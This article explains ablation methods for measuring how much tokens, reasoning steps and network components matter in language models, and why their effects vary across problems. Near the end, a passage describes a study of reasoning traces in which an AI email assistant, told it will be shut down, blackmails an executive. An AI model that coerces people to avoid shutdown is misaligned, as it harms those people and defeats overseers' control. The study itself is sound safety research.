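# Estimating the causal importance of tokens by ablation, and interpreting its variation across problems

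## What ablation measures

In an ablation study, researchers remove or replace one part of a system and measure how the system's behaviour changes. In research on large language models, the part may be a word in the prompt, a step in the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or a component inside the network. If the answers get much worse without the part, researchers count it as important.

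A token's causal importance often differs sharply from one problem to the next. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, all built from the same templates. They ran each question 100 times as written, then 100 times with each word or word fragment deleted in turn. The model answered one question correctly every time, but deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. On another question, which differed little except in the variables it named, the model was right only 8% of the time, and many single deletions raised its accuracy to nearly 100%.

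### Tokens, runs and components

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes an answer by picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A probability of 1 (certainty) has a log-probability of 0. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 becomes −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 becomes −4.6.

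The sampling temperature controls how the model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws at random, and it draws unlikely tokens more often as the temperature rises. Two runs (sampled outputs) on the same prompt can then give different answers. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Its tokens join the sequence and affect everything that comes after them.

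Each token position in a model has a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which are made up of neurons, transform the numbers at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any layer as the representation of the input plus the sum of everything that heads and MLP blocks have added so far. Because these contributions are added together, internal ablation is practical: an experimenter can replace one head's contribution and let the rest of the computation proceed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models that are small by current standards, and each has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks and between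 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

### The effect on a single problem

Call whatever the experimenter ablates the unit, and let Y be the score, such as accuracy or the log-probability of the right answer. The effect of the unit on problem i is

Δ_i = Y_i(intact) − Y_i(ablated).

If a model answers a problem correctly in 90% of runs with a sentence in place and in 60% without it, the sentence's effect on that problem is Δ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A positive Δ means the unit helped, and a negative Δ means the model did better without it. Barez and colleagues subtract in this order, but Clarke and colleagues subtract the other way round, so they report a fall in accuracy from 100% to 0% as −1.0. Comparing two papers therefore requires knowing which order each one uses.

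Δ_i is a causal quantity because the two conditions share the model and the problem and differ only in the experimenter's deliberate change. The model can be restarted from an identical state for each condition. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) notes that the network's activations and output are fixed once the input and the intervention are fixed. A score that comes straight from the model's probabilities, such as the log-probability of a given answer, thus needs only one pass in each condition. Accuracy on sampled text is harder to measure because Y_i is an average over all the runs the model might produce, and any experiment samples only some of them. Comparing one intact output with one ablated output shows very little about the effect of ablation, because two outputs from the same prompt already differ by chance, as *Visualizing token importance for black-box language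 models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) explains.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that ablations support claims about how an edit changes a score over a set of prompts, but that claims about what one prompt would have produced under an unobserved intervention mostly cannot be checked. This is compatible with Asiaee's point. Running the ablation on problem i answers the question only for that problem and that edit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, also distinguish what changed under an intervention from why the change would identify a particular mechanism. For example, patching a component might activate a parallel route that the model does not normally use, and the measured effect would then partly reflect that route.

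Δ_i also depends on the replacement, because it compares the unit with whatever is put in its place, such as zeros, an average value or material from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Activation patching overwrites some of the network's internal values with values saved from a different prompt. If the saved values come from "The Louvre is in", the experiment finds the components that handle which landmark the sentence names. If they come from an Italian version of the sentence, it finds the components that track the language, and the components that recall facts may show no effect. A component can therefore matter in one experiment and not in the other without either result being wrong.

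### Effect, mean and spread

Three questions about a unit's importance are easy to confuse: whether it matters on a given problem, how much it matters on average over a population of problems, and how much its importance varies across that population. An auditor who wants to know whether a person's name swayed a model's legal advice in one case needs the effect on that case. Someone deciding whether to drop a sentence from every prompt needs the mean. The variation helps determine whether a single account of what the unit does can hold for all the problems.

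The mean effect of an ablation doesn't show how much the effect varies across problems. Suppose a model solves four problems every time, and an experimenter ablates two units, A and B.

| Problem | Intact accuracy | Accuracy without A | Effect of A | Accuracy without B | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
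| 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both units have a mean effect of 0.25. Removing unit A makes the model somewhat less reliable on every problem. Unit B is indispensable to one problem and irrelevant to the other three, so its mean is not close to its effect on any of them. The standard deviation of the effects is 0 for A and 0.43 for B. Barez and colleagues propose coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect is at least some minimum size, which also distinguishes the two units. With the minimum at 0.2, A covers all four problems and B covers one. A mean near zero can also be misleading, because large effects in opposite directions cancel.

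In real models too, a set of units can matter for a task on average yet account for only a small part of what matters on any one example. For each example of a task, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units by estimated importance and measured the share that also ranked that high in at least half of the other examples. The median share was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. On most tasks, ablating the few neurons that did recur still reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size.

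A mean or a spread also needs a stated population. In Asiaee's terms, a reported score is an average over a declared distribution of inputs and a declared distribution of interventions, and changing either one changes the claim. Averaging a token's effect across problems also requires a rule for matching tokens, such as by template slot or grammatical role, because a word like "hard" appears in only some questions, whereas attention head 7 in layer 3 is the same component on every problem.

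Medical statisticians encountered these distinctions earlier, in N-of-1 trials, which switch each patient back and forth between treatments. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) shows that testing whether a treatment has any effect and estimating its effect on a particular patient require different analyses, which can give quite different results on the same data.

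### Where the spread comes from

Suppose a study reports Δ for a few hundred problems, with values from −0.3 to 1. Some of that variation may arise because the unit does more on some problems than on others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) looked for such differences in gpt2-small, an early and well-studied language model. They measured the effect of each connection between components exactly, by running the network with that connection altered on each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. They computed the scores from the model's output probabilities, so sampling did not contribute to this variation.

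Randomness between runs can by itself produce a wide spread in Δ across problems. Suppose a unit has no effect, and the model solves each problem half the time. With one intact run and one ablated run per problem, about a quarter of the problems will have Δ = 1, a quarter will have Δ = −1, and the rest will have Δ = 0. These results would look like strong evidence that the unit's role depends on the problem.

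The choice of replacement also adds variation, because many studies use a different replacement for each problem. One may change a single name in the prompt, while another changes the whole scene. In the gpt2-small measurements, each input had its own altered version, so the variation reflects differences between replacements as well as real differences between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues instead made the replacement by adding random noise to the input, the connections identified as important changed with the strength of the noise.

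Approximation in the estimator can also add variation. Measuring every connection exactly takes at least one pass through the network per connection and input, so large studies often estimate the effects from gradients, multiplying the slope of the score with respect to an activation by the change in that activation. This estimate is accurate only where the score changes roughly linearly with the activation. For the simplest version of this method, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, whereas for exact effects it was about half the mean. Li and Subramani compared two fast methods on the same examples and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two methods' scores. Some of the turnover among their neurons may therefore come from the estimator, though both methods showed the same gap between neurons and larger components.

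The scale of the score can also create differences between problems. If the model's intact accuracy on a problem is 8%, ablation cannot lower it by more than 8 percentage points, however much the model relies on the unit. Even away from such limits, equal changes in log-odds can produce different changes in probability. If an ablation lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2 on two problems, a probability of 0.5 falls by 0.38 to 0.12, while a probability of 0.99 falls by only 0.06 to 0.93.

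More runs reduce only the randomness between runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes the same point about benchmark scores, where averaging repeated answers reduces the sampling noise but not the variation between questions. The law of total variance separates the two. Repeating a gradient estimate on the same input reproduces the same approximation error, and repeating an ablation with the same replacement doesn't show what other replacements would do. Adding problems doesn't reduce the real variation across problems, but it does give more precise estimates of that variation and of the mean.

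Averaging over repeated samples handles randomness better than switching it off. Wang calls fixing the random seed brittle because it works only for exactly the same model, and notes that lowering the temperature changes the expected score, so the study measures a different quantity. Sampling noise probably matters a lot. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, this noise was typically larger than the variation between questions in how the two models differed. An intact and an ablated version of one model may not follow that pattern, but a table of single-run results still deserves suspicion until the runs are repeated.

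### Necessity and sufficiency

Δ as defined above tests necessity, meaning whether removing the unit breaks the behaviour. Sufficiency means that restoring the unit brings the behaviour back in a setting where it has already failed. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other, and they show why with two toy circuits. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour. In both toy circuits, components A and B feed a component C.

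If C needs both A and B, breaking either one breaks the output, and restoring A alone when both are broken doesn't repair it. If either one is enough, breaking A alone does no damage because B still works, and restoring A alone when both are broken repairs the output. An experimenter who removes only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters in the second circuit.

Restoration tests can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's value brings back the right answer, because that value already reflects the head's output, so the test doesn't reveal that the head is also necessary.

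Real models contain something like the second toy circuit. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little for a task until an experimenter ablates the head that normally does it, and then do part of that head's work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one estimate that backup heads restore about 70% of the ablated head's contribution, so its Δ is about 30% of that contribution. Backup can affect the spread of Δ as well as its mean. If only some problems have a second route to the answer, Δ will vary across problems even if the unit contributes the same amount to each.

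## Choosing how to remove a token or component

A language model has no built-in way to omit a token or component. Removing a token either makes its neighbors adjacent or puts something else in its place. An ablated attention head still adds a vector to the residual stream, even if that vector is all zeros. Every method therefore changes something besides its target, and this side effect often differs between problems.

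### Deleting, replacing and masking text

The simplest method is to delete the token and run the model on the shorter text. Every later token then moves one position earlier. If the experimenter retokenizes the edited text, neighbouring tokens can change too. For example, if a tokenizer splits "very unhappy" into "very", "un" and "happy", deleting the middle token leaves "veryhappy", which the tokenizer might split differently. Deletion can also break a word, as when "hard-working" becomes "-working", or reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "not" disappears. In such cases Δ reflects the model's response to a new text as well as the loss of the old token.

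Replacement keeps later tokens in place if the new text has the same number of tokens as the old. Some experimenters use a filler such as an underscore or a padding token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains why this is not neutral for most models. A model trained to fill in masked tokens learns that the mask means "no information here", but an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from those before it, has not learned to treat any token that way. A random word is more familiar to the model, but it adds its own meaning. A matched word, such as "Alice" for "Mary", preserves the grammar, but the experiment then tests whether the answer depends on which name appears, not on whether there is a name at all.

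Attention masking leaves the token in place and prevents other positions from attending to it. An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights, so setting one score to negative infinity gives that position a weight of zero. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses masking because deletion would shift positions and require retokenizing the text.

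As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate values for each token in a key-value cache and uses them to compute the values for later tokens. If the experimenter masks a token only after the model has processed the whole prompt, the values stored for later tokens already contain information from the masked one.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured how much this matters. They gave three models 600 histories in which a later record replaced an earlier one, then asked about the earlier state. In one history, a character's creator changes from a man employed by Dark Horse Comics to a man employed by Pixar, and the model must say who employed the original creator. Qwen3-4B answered 74% of the questions correctly when the old record was masked after reading. When they recomputed the later tokens' values with the record hidden, keeping every position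 fixed, accuracy fell to 32.7%. When they moved the later tokens up to close the gap, without recomputing their contents, accuracy stayed at 74%. Across the three models, recomputing lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 percentage points, while moving the tokens changed it by at most about one point.

| Method | Positions of later tokens | Tokenization and grammar | Values computed for later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
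| Delete and rerun | Shift | Either can change | Contain nothing from the token |
| Replace and rerun | Fixed if the token count matches | Grammar survives if the replacement fits | Contain the replacement's content |
| Mask while the model reads | Fixed | Unchanged | Contain nothing from the token |
| Mask after the model has read | Fixed | Unchanged | Still contain information from the token |

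Even a clean edit can understate a token's importance, because models often recover from damaged text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on prompts corrupted by deleting words, replacing them with function words, shuffling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. Deletion and replacement did the most damage and irrelevant sentences the least, but the models still answered many corrupted prompts correctly. A Δ near zero may therefore mean that the model used the rest of the prompt to make up for the missing word.

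Reasoning text raises the same problem. In *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023), Leo Gao changed one number in GPT-4's written solutions to school mathematics problems, discarded everything after it and let the model continue. When the original answer had been right, the new answer was also right 68% of the time. In *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), Kang, Musker and colleagues investigated why, using a smaller reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it added three-digit numbers. When they changed a digit in one intermediate step, the next sum followed the change in 21.1% of cases. This rose to 73.3% when they forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unedited problems. With patterns recorded from other edited problems it was 14.7%, so freezing the attention was not enough to produce the rise. The edit itself appears to shift attention away from the edited digit, so the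 model may rely on that digit much more in an unedited solution than the replacement test suggests. Experimenters can avoid introducing an error by having the model rewrite the whole step.

### Deletion and masking on the same tokens

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that results depend on whether the experimenter masks or replaces tokens, and recommends using identical edits when comparing attribution methods. It is even more useful to compare two edits directly on the same tokens, as Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) do for reasoning traces in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*.

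They tested one model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and OlympiadBench. They scored each token by how many standard deviations its log-probability was above or below the average for its trace, then selected high-scoring, low-scoring and random windows of text. Each selection had a budget of 20% of the tokens. In the deletion condition, they cut the selected tokens and the original answer, then had the model write a new answer without random sampling. In the masking condition, they kept the tokens but prevented later reasoning and answer tokens from attending to them. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

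| Tokens removed | MATH, deleted | MATH, masked | OlympiadBench, deleted | OlympiadBench, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High relative log-probability | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Random | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Low relative log-probability | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The three kinds of window ranked in the same order under both methods on both datasets. Deletion did more damage in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.5 points, but without error bars these gaps are too small to interpret. The agreement makes sense given what Zhou and colleagues found. Zeng and colleagues applied the mask while the model was processing the rest of the trace, so in both conditions the later tokens' values contained nothing from the selected tokens. The conditions differed mainly in token positions and in how the remaining text joined up.

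These are averages, and a study of variation across problems also needs the correlation between the two sets of Δ_i, which the table doesn't give. Removing a fifth of the reasoning caused strikingly small losses, so much of what the model wrote was probably redundant, at least for reaching an answer once the rest of the trace was in place.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The three standard replacements for the output of a component inside the network are zeros, the component's average output over a set of inputs, and its output on another input. Using the output on another input is called resample ablation. When the experimenter chooses that input to differ from the original in one particular respect, this is called patching from a counterfactual prompt.

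It helps to split a component's output on input x into two parts,

a(x) = μ + d(x),

where μ is the average over the reference inputs and d(x) is whatever is specific to x. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps μ and removes only d(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and swaps d(x) for d(x′), which may point the model towards a different answer.

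Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the component to contribute anything. A large effect doesn't show that the component carries information about the problem, because a head might add nearly the same numbers on every input and later layers might depend on them. Zeroing that head would then break the model on every problem. As Li and Subramani point out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. Mean ablation tests whether the model needs the input-specific part of the component's output. The mean is closer to the usual range, but the component may never produce it. For example, a neuron whose value is always near −1 or +1 can have a mean of 0. Resample ablation uses a value that the component does produce, and taking that value from a counterfactual prompt narrows the test to whether the component carries the chosen difference between the prompts.

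Some studies find little difference between zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the performance drops under the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five families had average activations very close to zero, so the two methods were almost the same operation. In GPT-2, the averages were often far from zero. An experimenter can check these averages with little computation before choosing a method.

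The choice of ablation method matters much more when an experiment keeps a few components and replaces all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when used to remove a set of components. When only that set was kept, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with the other components zeroed and in 3% with them resampled. Most of what the model writes at a position makes the predicted token less likely, so zeroing everything else removes that effect and makes the retained set look more capable than it is.

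### How far an ablation moves the model from its normal states

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), an early guide that helped set current practice, compares two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the numbers that represent a key token, and swapping the token for a similar one. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. On indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the two methods picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small, and noise gave a negative score to a head that earlier work had found helpful. Zhang and Nanda concluded that noise probably puts the model in states it never normally enters, and recommended swapping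 tokens.

The following year Heimersheim and Nanda likewise preferred counterfactual prompts to zero and mean ablation, partly because such prompts tend to disturb the model less. They advised using small differences between prompts when looking for relevant components, and a wide range of differences when confirming that a proposed circuit is complete.

Later work has weakened the assumption that natural replacement values keep the model in a natural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric counterexample in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal states of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from one point and the second's from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each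 value is normal on its own. Some departures are harmless because later layers don't respond to them. Others activate the dormant parallel pathways that Lin and Liu warn about, and the output can then match the experimenter's hypothesis exactly. How often this happens is unsettled, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute over how common these pathways are. It also cites evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and patched activations.

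Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how the same nominal ablation can have a different strength on each problem. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. Let a neuron's activation be a on the original statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint between them and let h = (a − a′)/2. A replacement value v then has the dose

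λ = (v − m) / h.

The intact value has a dose of 1, and the partner's value has a dose of −1. At a dose of 0, the neuron carries no information about which statement the model was given.

Suppose a neuron has the values 4 and 2 on one pair, so m = 3 and h = 1. Zero ablation then has a dose of −3, which goes well past the counterfactual. On another pair the values are 3.5 and 2.5, so h = 0.5 and the dose is −6. If the dataset average is 3, mean ablation has a dose of 0 on both pairs, but −3 on a third pair with values 5 and 4. If Δ differed between pairs, part of the difference could come from the dose, even if the neuron played the same role in each. Patching in the partner's own value fixes the dose at −1 for every pair. This requires matched pairs, which are easy to construct for true and false statements but much harder for open-ended reasoning.

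Another response is optimal ablation, which Li and Subramani describe as replacing a component with the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions. Any effect that remains is harder to blame on a badly chosen constant. However, the experimenter has to find the constant for each component, and it still can't vary with the problem. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the replacement can also change which circuit a search recovers.

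### Redundancy and self-repair

No choice of replacement solves the problem of backup. Suppose a prompt gives the same date in sentences A and B, and the model needs only one mention.

| Sentences present | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Ablating either sentence alone has no effect (Δ_A = Δ_B = 0), while ablating both gives Δ_AB = 1. The interaction, Δ_AB − Δ_A − Δ_B, is therefore 1, which is the entire effect. If the model had needed both sentences, ablating either one or both would have had an effect of 1, and the interaction would have been 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

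*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a case close to this in GPT-2 small. When the model completes the sentence with "Mary", three attention heads called name movers do much to produce the name. The measure was the gap between the logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for the right name and the wrong one. Ablating all three name movers changed this gap by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight known backup heads made up for most of the loss, and ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

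To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranked heads by how much the effect increased. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation and 0.5 for guessing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the probability fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage. The method works only if the main components are already known.

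Researchers disagree about what self-repair is. Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that take over after ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating units were already active and opposing the main component, and that ablation only removes what they opposed. On their true-or-false task, 68 of 81 units downstream of the main neurons had effects that changed reliably and linearly with the dose, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main signal. They tested only one task in depth, though seven heads in the GPT-2 name task fitted the same pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a gradual response that could fit both accounts. As the experimenters removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the response from backup heads grew, while heads that normally suppress copied words weakened almost to nothing.

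### Sharing the effect with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives redundant units a share of the effect. The experimenter removes the units one by one, records how much each removal lowers the score, and averages each unit's drops over every possible order. In the example with the date, removing A first lowers the score by 0, and then removing B lowers it by 1. Reversing the order swaps these values, so each sentence averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full effect of 1. If three sentences repeated the date, each would receive a third.

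For n units, with v(S) as the score when only the units in S are intact, the Shapley value of unit i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that excludes i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the units in S outlast i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the formula to teams of models, lists the four conditions that only this rule satisfies: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable units get equal shares, a unit that never changes the score gets nothing, and the shares add when two games are combined.

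Each sentence's Shapley value is 0.5 whether the model needs both sentences or either one is enough. The single and joint effects distinguish these cases, so a study should report them too. Shapley values also still vary across problems because of backup. Sentence A's value is 1 on a problem where the date appears only in A and 0.5 on a problem that repeats the date, whereas single ablation would give 1 and 0.

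The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of the units, as *TokenShapley* (2025) notes, and n units have 2ⁿ subsets. Ten sentences require 1,024 scores and twenty require 1,048,576. If each score is the accuracy over 100 sampled runs, ten sentences require 102,400 runs for one problem. Sampling removal orders at random takes much less computation but adds a source of error to each estimate. With twenty units, 200 random orders need at most 3,802 scores, because every order starts with all the units and ends with none, and each adds at most 19 subsets in between.

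When the model's output is random and the experimenter samples a new answer each time the formula uses the same subset, the terms no longer cancel and the shares may not add up to the total. *llmSHAP* (2025) recommends storing each subset's result and reusing it, which guarantees that the shares add up. Stored results can still be noisy, so each one should be an average over many runs.

A Shapley value also has every problem of the ablation used to compute it. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) cautions that its Shapley values describe dependence under a particular definition of absence, since deleting a sentence can break a chain of facts. The calculation relies heavily on prompts with many parts missing, which are the least like normal text. For reasoning traces, it includes subsets that contain a conclusion without the steps leading to it. A reader of Gao's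 post objected that removing steps in any order suits language models poorly. Shapley values are most useful for a handful of sentences or components that the experimenter already suspects overlap.

### Matching the intervention to the question

When two methods suit the question, running both on a few dozen problems and comparing their effects on each one shows how much of the variation across problems depends on the method. Masking and component ablation need code that intercepts the model's computation, and code attached at the wrong point can ablate the wrong thing without raising an error.

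| Question | Intervention | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change if the prompt lacked this word? | Delete it and rerun | Broken words or a changed meaning |
| Does the answer depend on which name, number or fact appears here? | Swap in several matched alternatives of the same length | The model may detect and correct the edit |
| Do later tokens need information from this one? | Mask it while the model reads | Other tokens may supply the same information |
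| Does the model return to this token after reading the prompt? | Mask it after the model has read | Later tokens still hold its information |
| Does the model need any output from this component? | Zero ablation | An abnormal state, with a different dose on each problem |
| Does the model need this component's input-specific output? | Mean ablation over a stated set of inputs | The average may be a value that never occurs |
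| Does this component carry one particular distinction? | Patch from a prompt that differs only in that respect | The test misses everything the two prompts share |
| Could another unit be compensating? | Ablate the units separately and together | The experimenter has to guess which units to pair |
| How much credit should each of a few overlapping units get? | Shapley values, reported with single and joint effects | Cost, and prompts with many parts missing |

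## Measuring a reasoning step by resampling it

Deleting a sentence from a finished chain of thought leaves in place everything the model wrote because of it. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) describes a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, it decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads to the right answer, 19. Deleting only that sentence would probably change nothing, because the conversion and its result would still be in the text. But when the model generates the rest of the trace again from that point, it is much more likely to reach 19 if the sentence is kept.

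Resampling a step tests what the model would have written in its place and where that would have led. Its results can differ from those of deletion. For example, deleting the result of a routine calculation may break the later steps that use it, but a model restarted just before the calculation will nearly always do it again, so resampling assigns it little importance.

Removing steps is still the right way to test which parts of a finished trace are enough to support the answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) cut steps one at a time from correct mathematical solutions. They accepted a cut only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five samples and the shortened text remained fairly probable under the model. With their best method, the remaining steps averaged 18% to 31% of the shortest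 prefix sufficient to reach the answer. Working from a fixed trace can also take much less computation. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues estimate each unit's effect on the log-probability of later text, and the number of passes through the model grows only linearly with the number of units.

### The resampling procedure

Bogdan and colleagues measure the importance of sentence S_i in four steps.

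1. Cut the trace just before S_i and sample 100 rollouts, which are new continuations that run to a final answer. Each starts with some sentence T_i in place of S_i.
2. Cut the trace just after S_i and sample 100 rollouts from there.
3. Discard the rollouts from step 1 in which T_i means much the same as S_i.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

The rollouts from step 2 can be reused in step 1 for the next sentence, so the procedure needs about 100 rollouts per sentence. A trace of 144 sentences, the average length in the study, needs about 14,400 rollouts.

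For step 3, a separate model converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, and falls as they diverge. Bogdan and colleagues count two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, but the share varies from sentence to sentence.

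Step 4 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If answer k has probability p_k in one distribution and q_k in another, then

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k).

The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 50% of the time without a sentence and 90% of the time with it, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 nats.

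Let A_i be the final answer with S_i in place and A′_i the answer after resampling from just before it. Leaving out step 3 gives the resampling importance,

D_KL[ p(A′_i) ‖ p(A_i) ],

and including it gives the counterfactual importance,

D_KL[ p(A′_i | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A_i) ],

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The filter matters because a rollout that starts by restating S_i provides little information about what happens without it. It can also leave very little data. When fewer than about ten rollouts survive, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge, the estimate becomes highly variable.

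They applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems, chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Another language model labelled every sentence by its function. Sentences that set out a plan, and those that expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step, had higher counterfactual importance on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same problems.

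Calculations ranked highest under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Forced answers change when a calculation supplies the result, even if an earlier plan had already made that calculation nearly inevitable. The two rankings are compatible because forced answering locates where the answer becomes available, while resampling locates where the model's course changes. Both rankings are averages by sentence type over ten problems of medium difficulty, so they don't show how much a plan's importance varies between problems.

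### Ideas that come back

A model can drop an idea from one sentence and return to it three sentences later. Counterfactual importance then understates the idea's effect, because many of the rollouts meant to lack it still contain it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by resampling repeatedly. They cut the trace at the target sentence, sample a new continuation and search it for the sentence most similar to the target. If the similarity is above the threshold, they cut again at that point and resample. The number of rounds an idea survives is its resilience. They then define counterfactual++ importance as

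D_KL[ p(A′_i | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A_i) ],

which compares the original with rollouts in which nothing similar appears at any later point.

Their main test was a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. The traces often contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader might take as the motive. These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, the lowest resilience of any category, and their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. Ordinary counterfactual importance had been roughly equal across all the categories, so these differences appeared only after accounting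 for ideas that return.

The condition "for every j ≥ i" can bias the estimate because it selects rollouts by what happens after the edit. Once the model has decided to cooperate, it is unlikely to return to a blackmail plan. An experimenter who sampled once and kept only the plan-free rollouts would therefore tend to keep cooperative ones, and the plan would seem to influence the decision even if the decision came first. Cutting and resampling each time the plan recurs is better because it intervenes on the plan instead of selecting rollouts that happen to lack it.

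### Handwritten and resampled sentences

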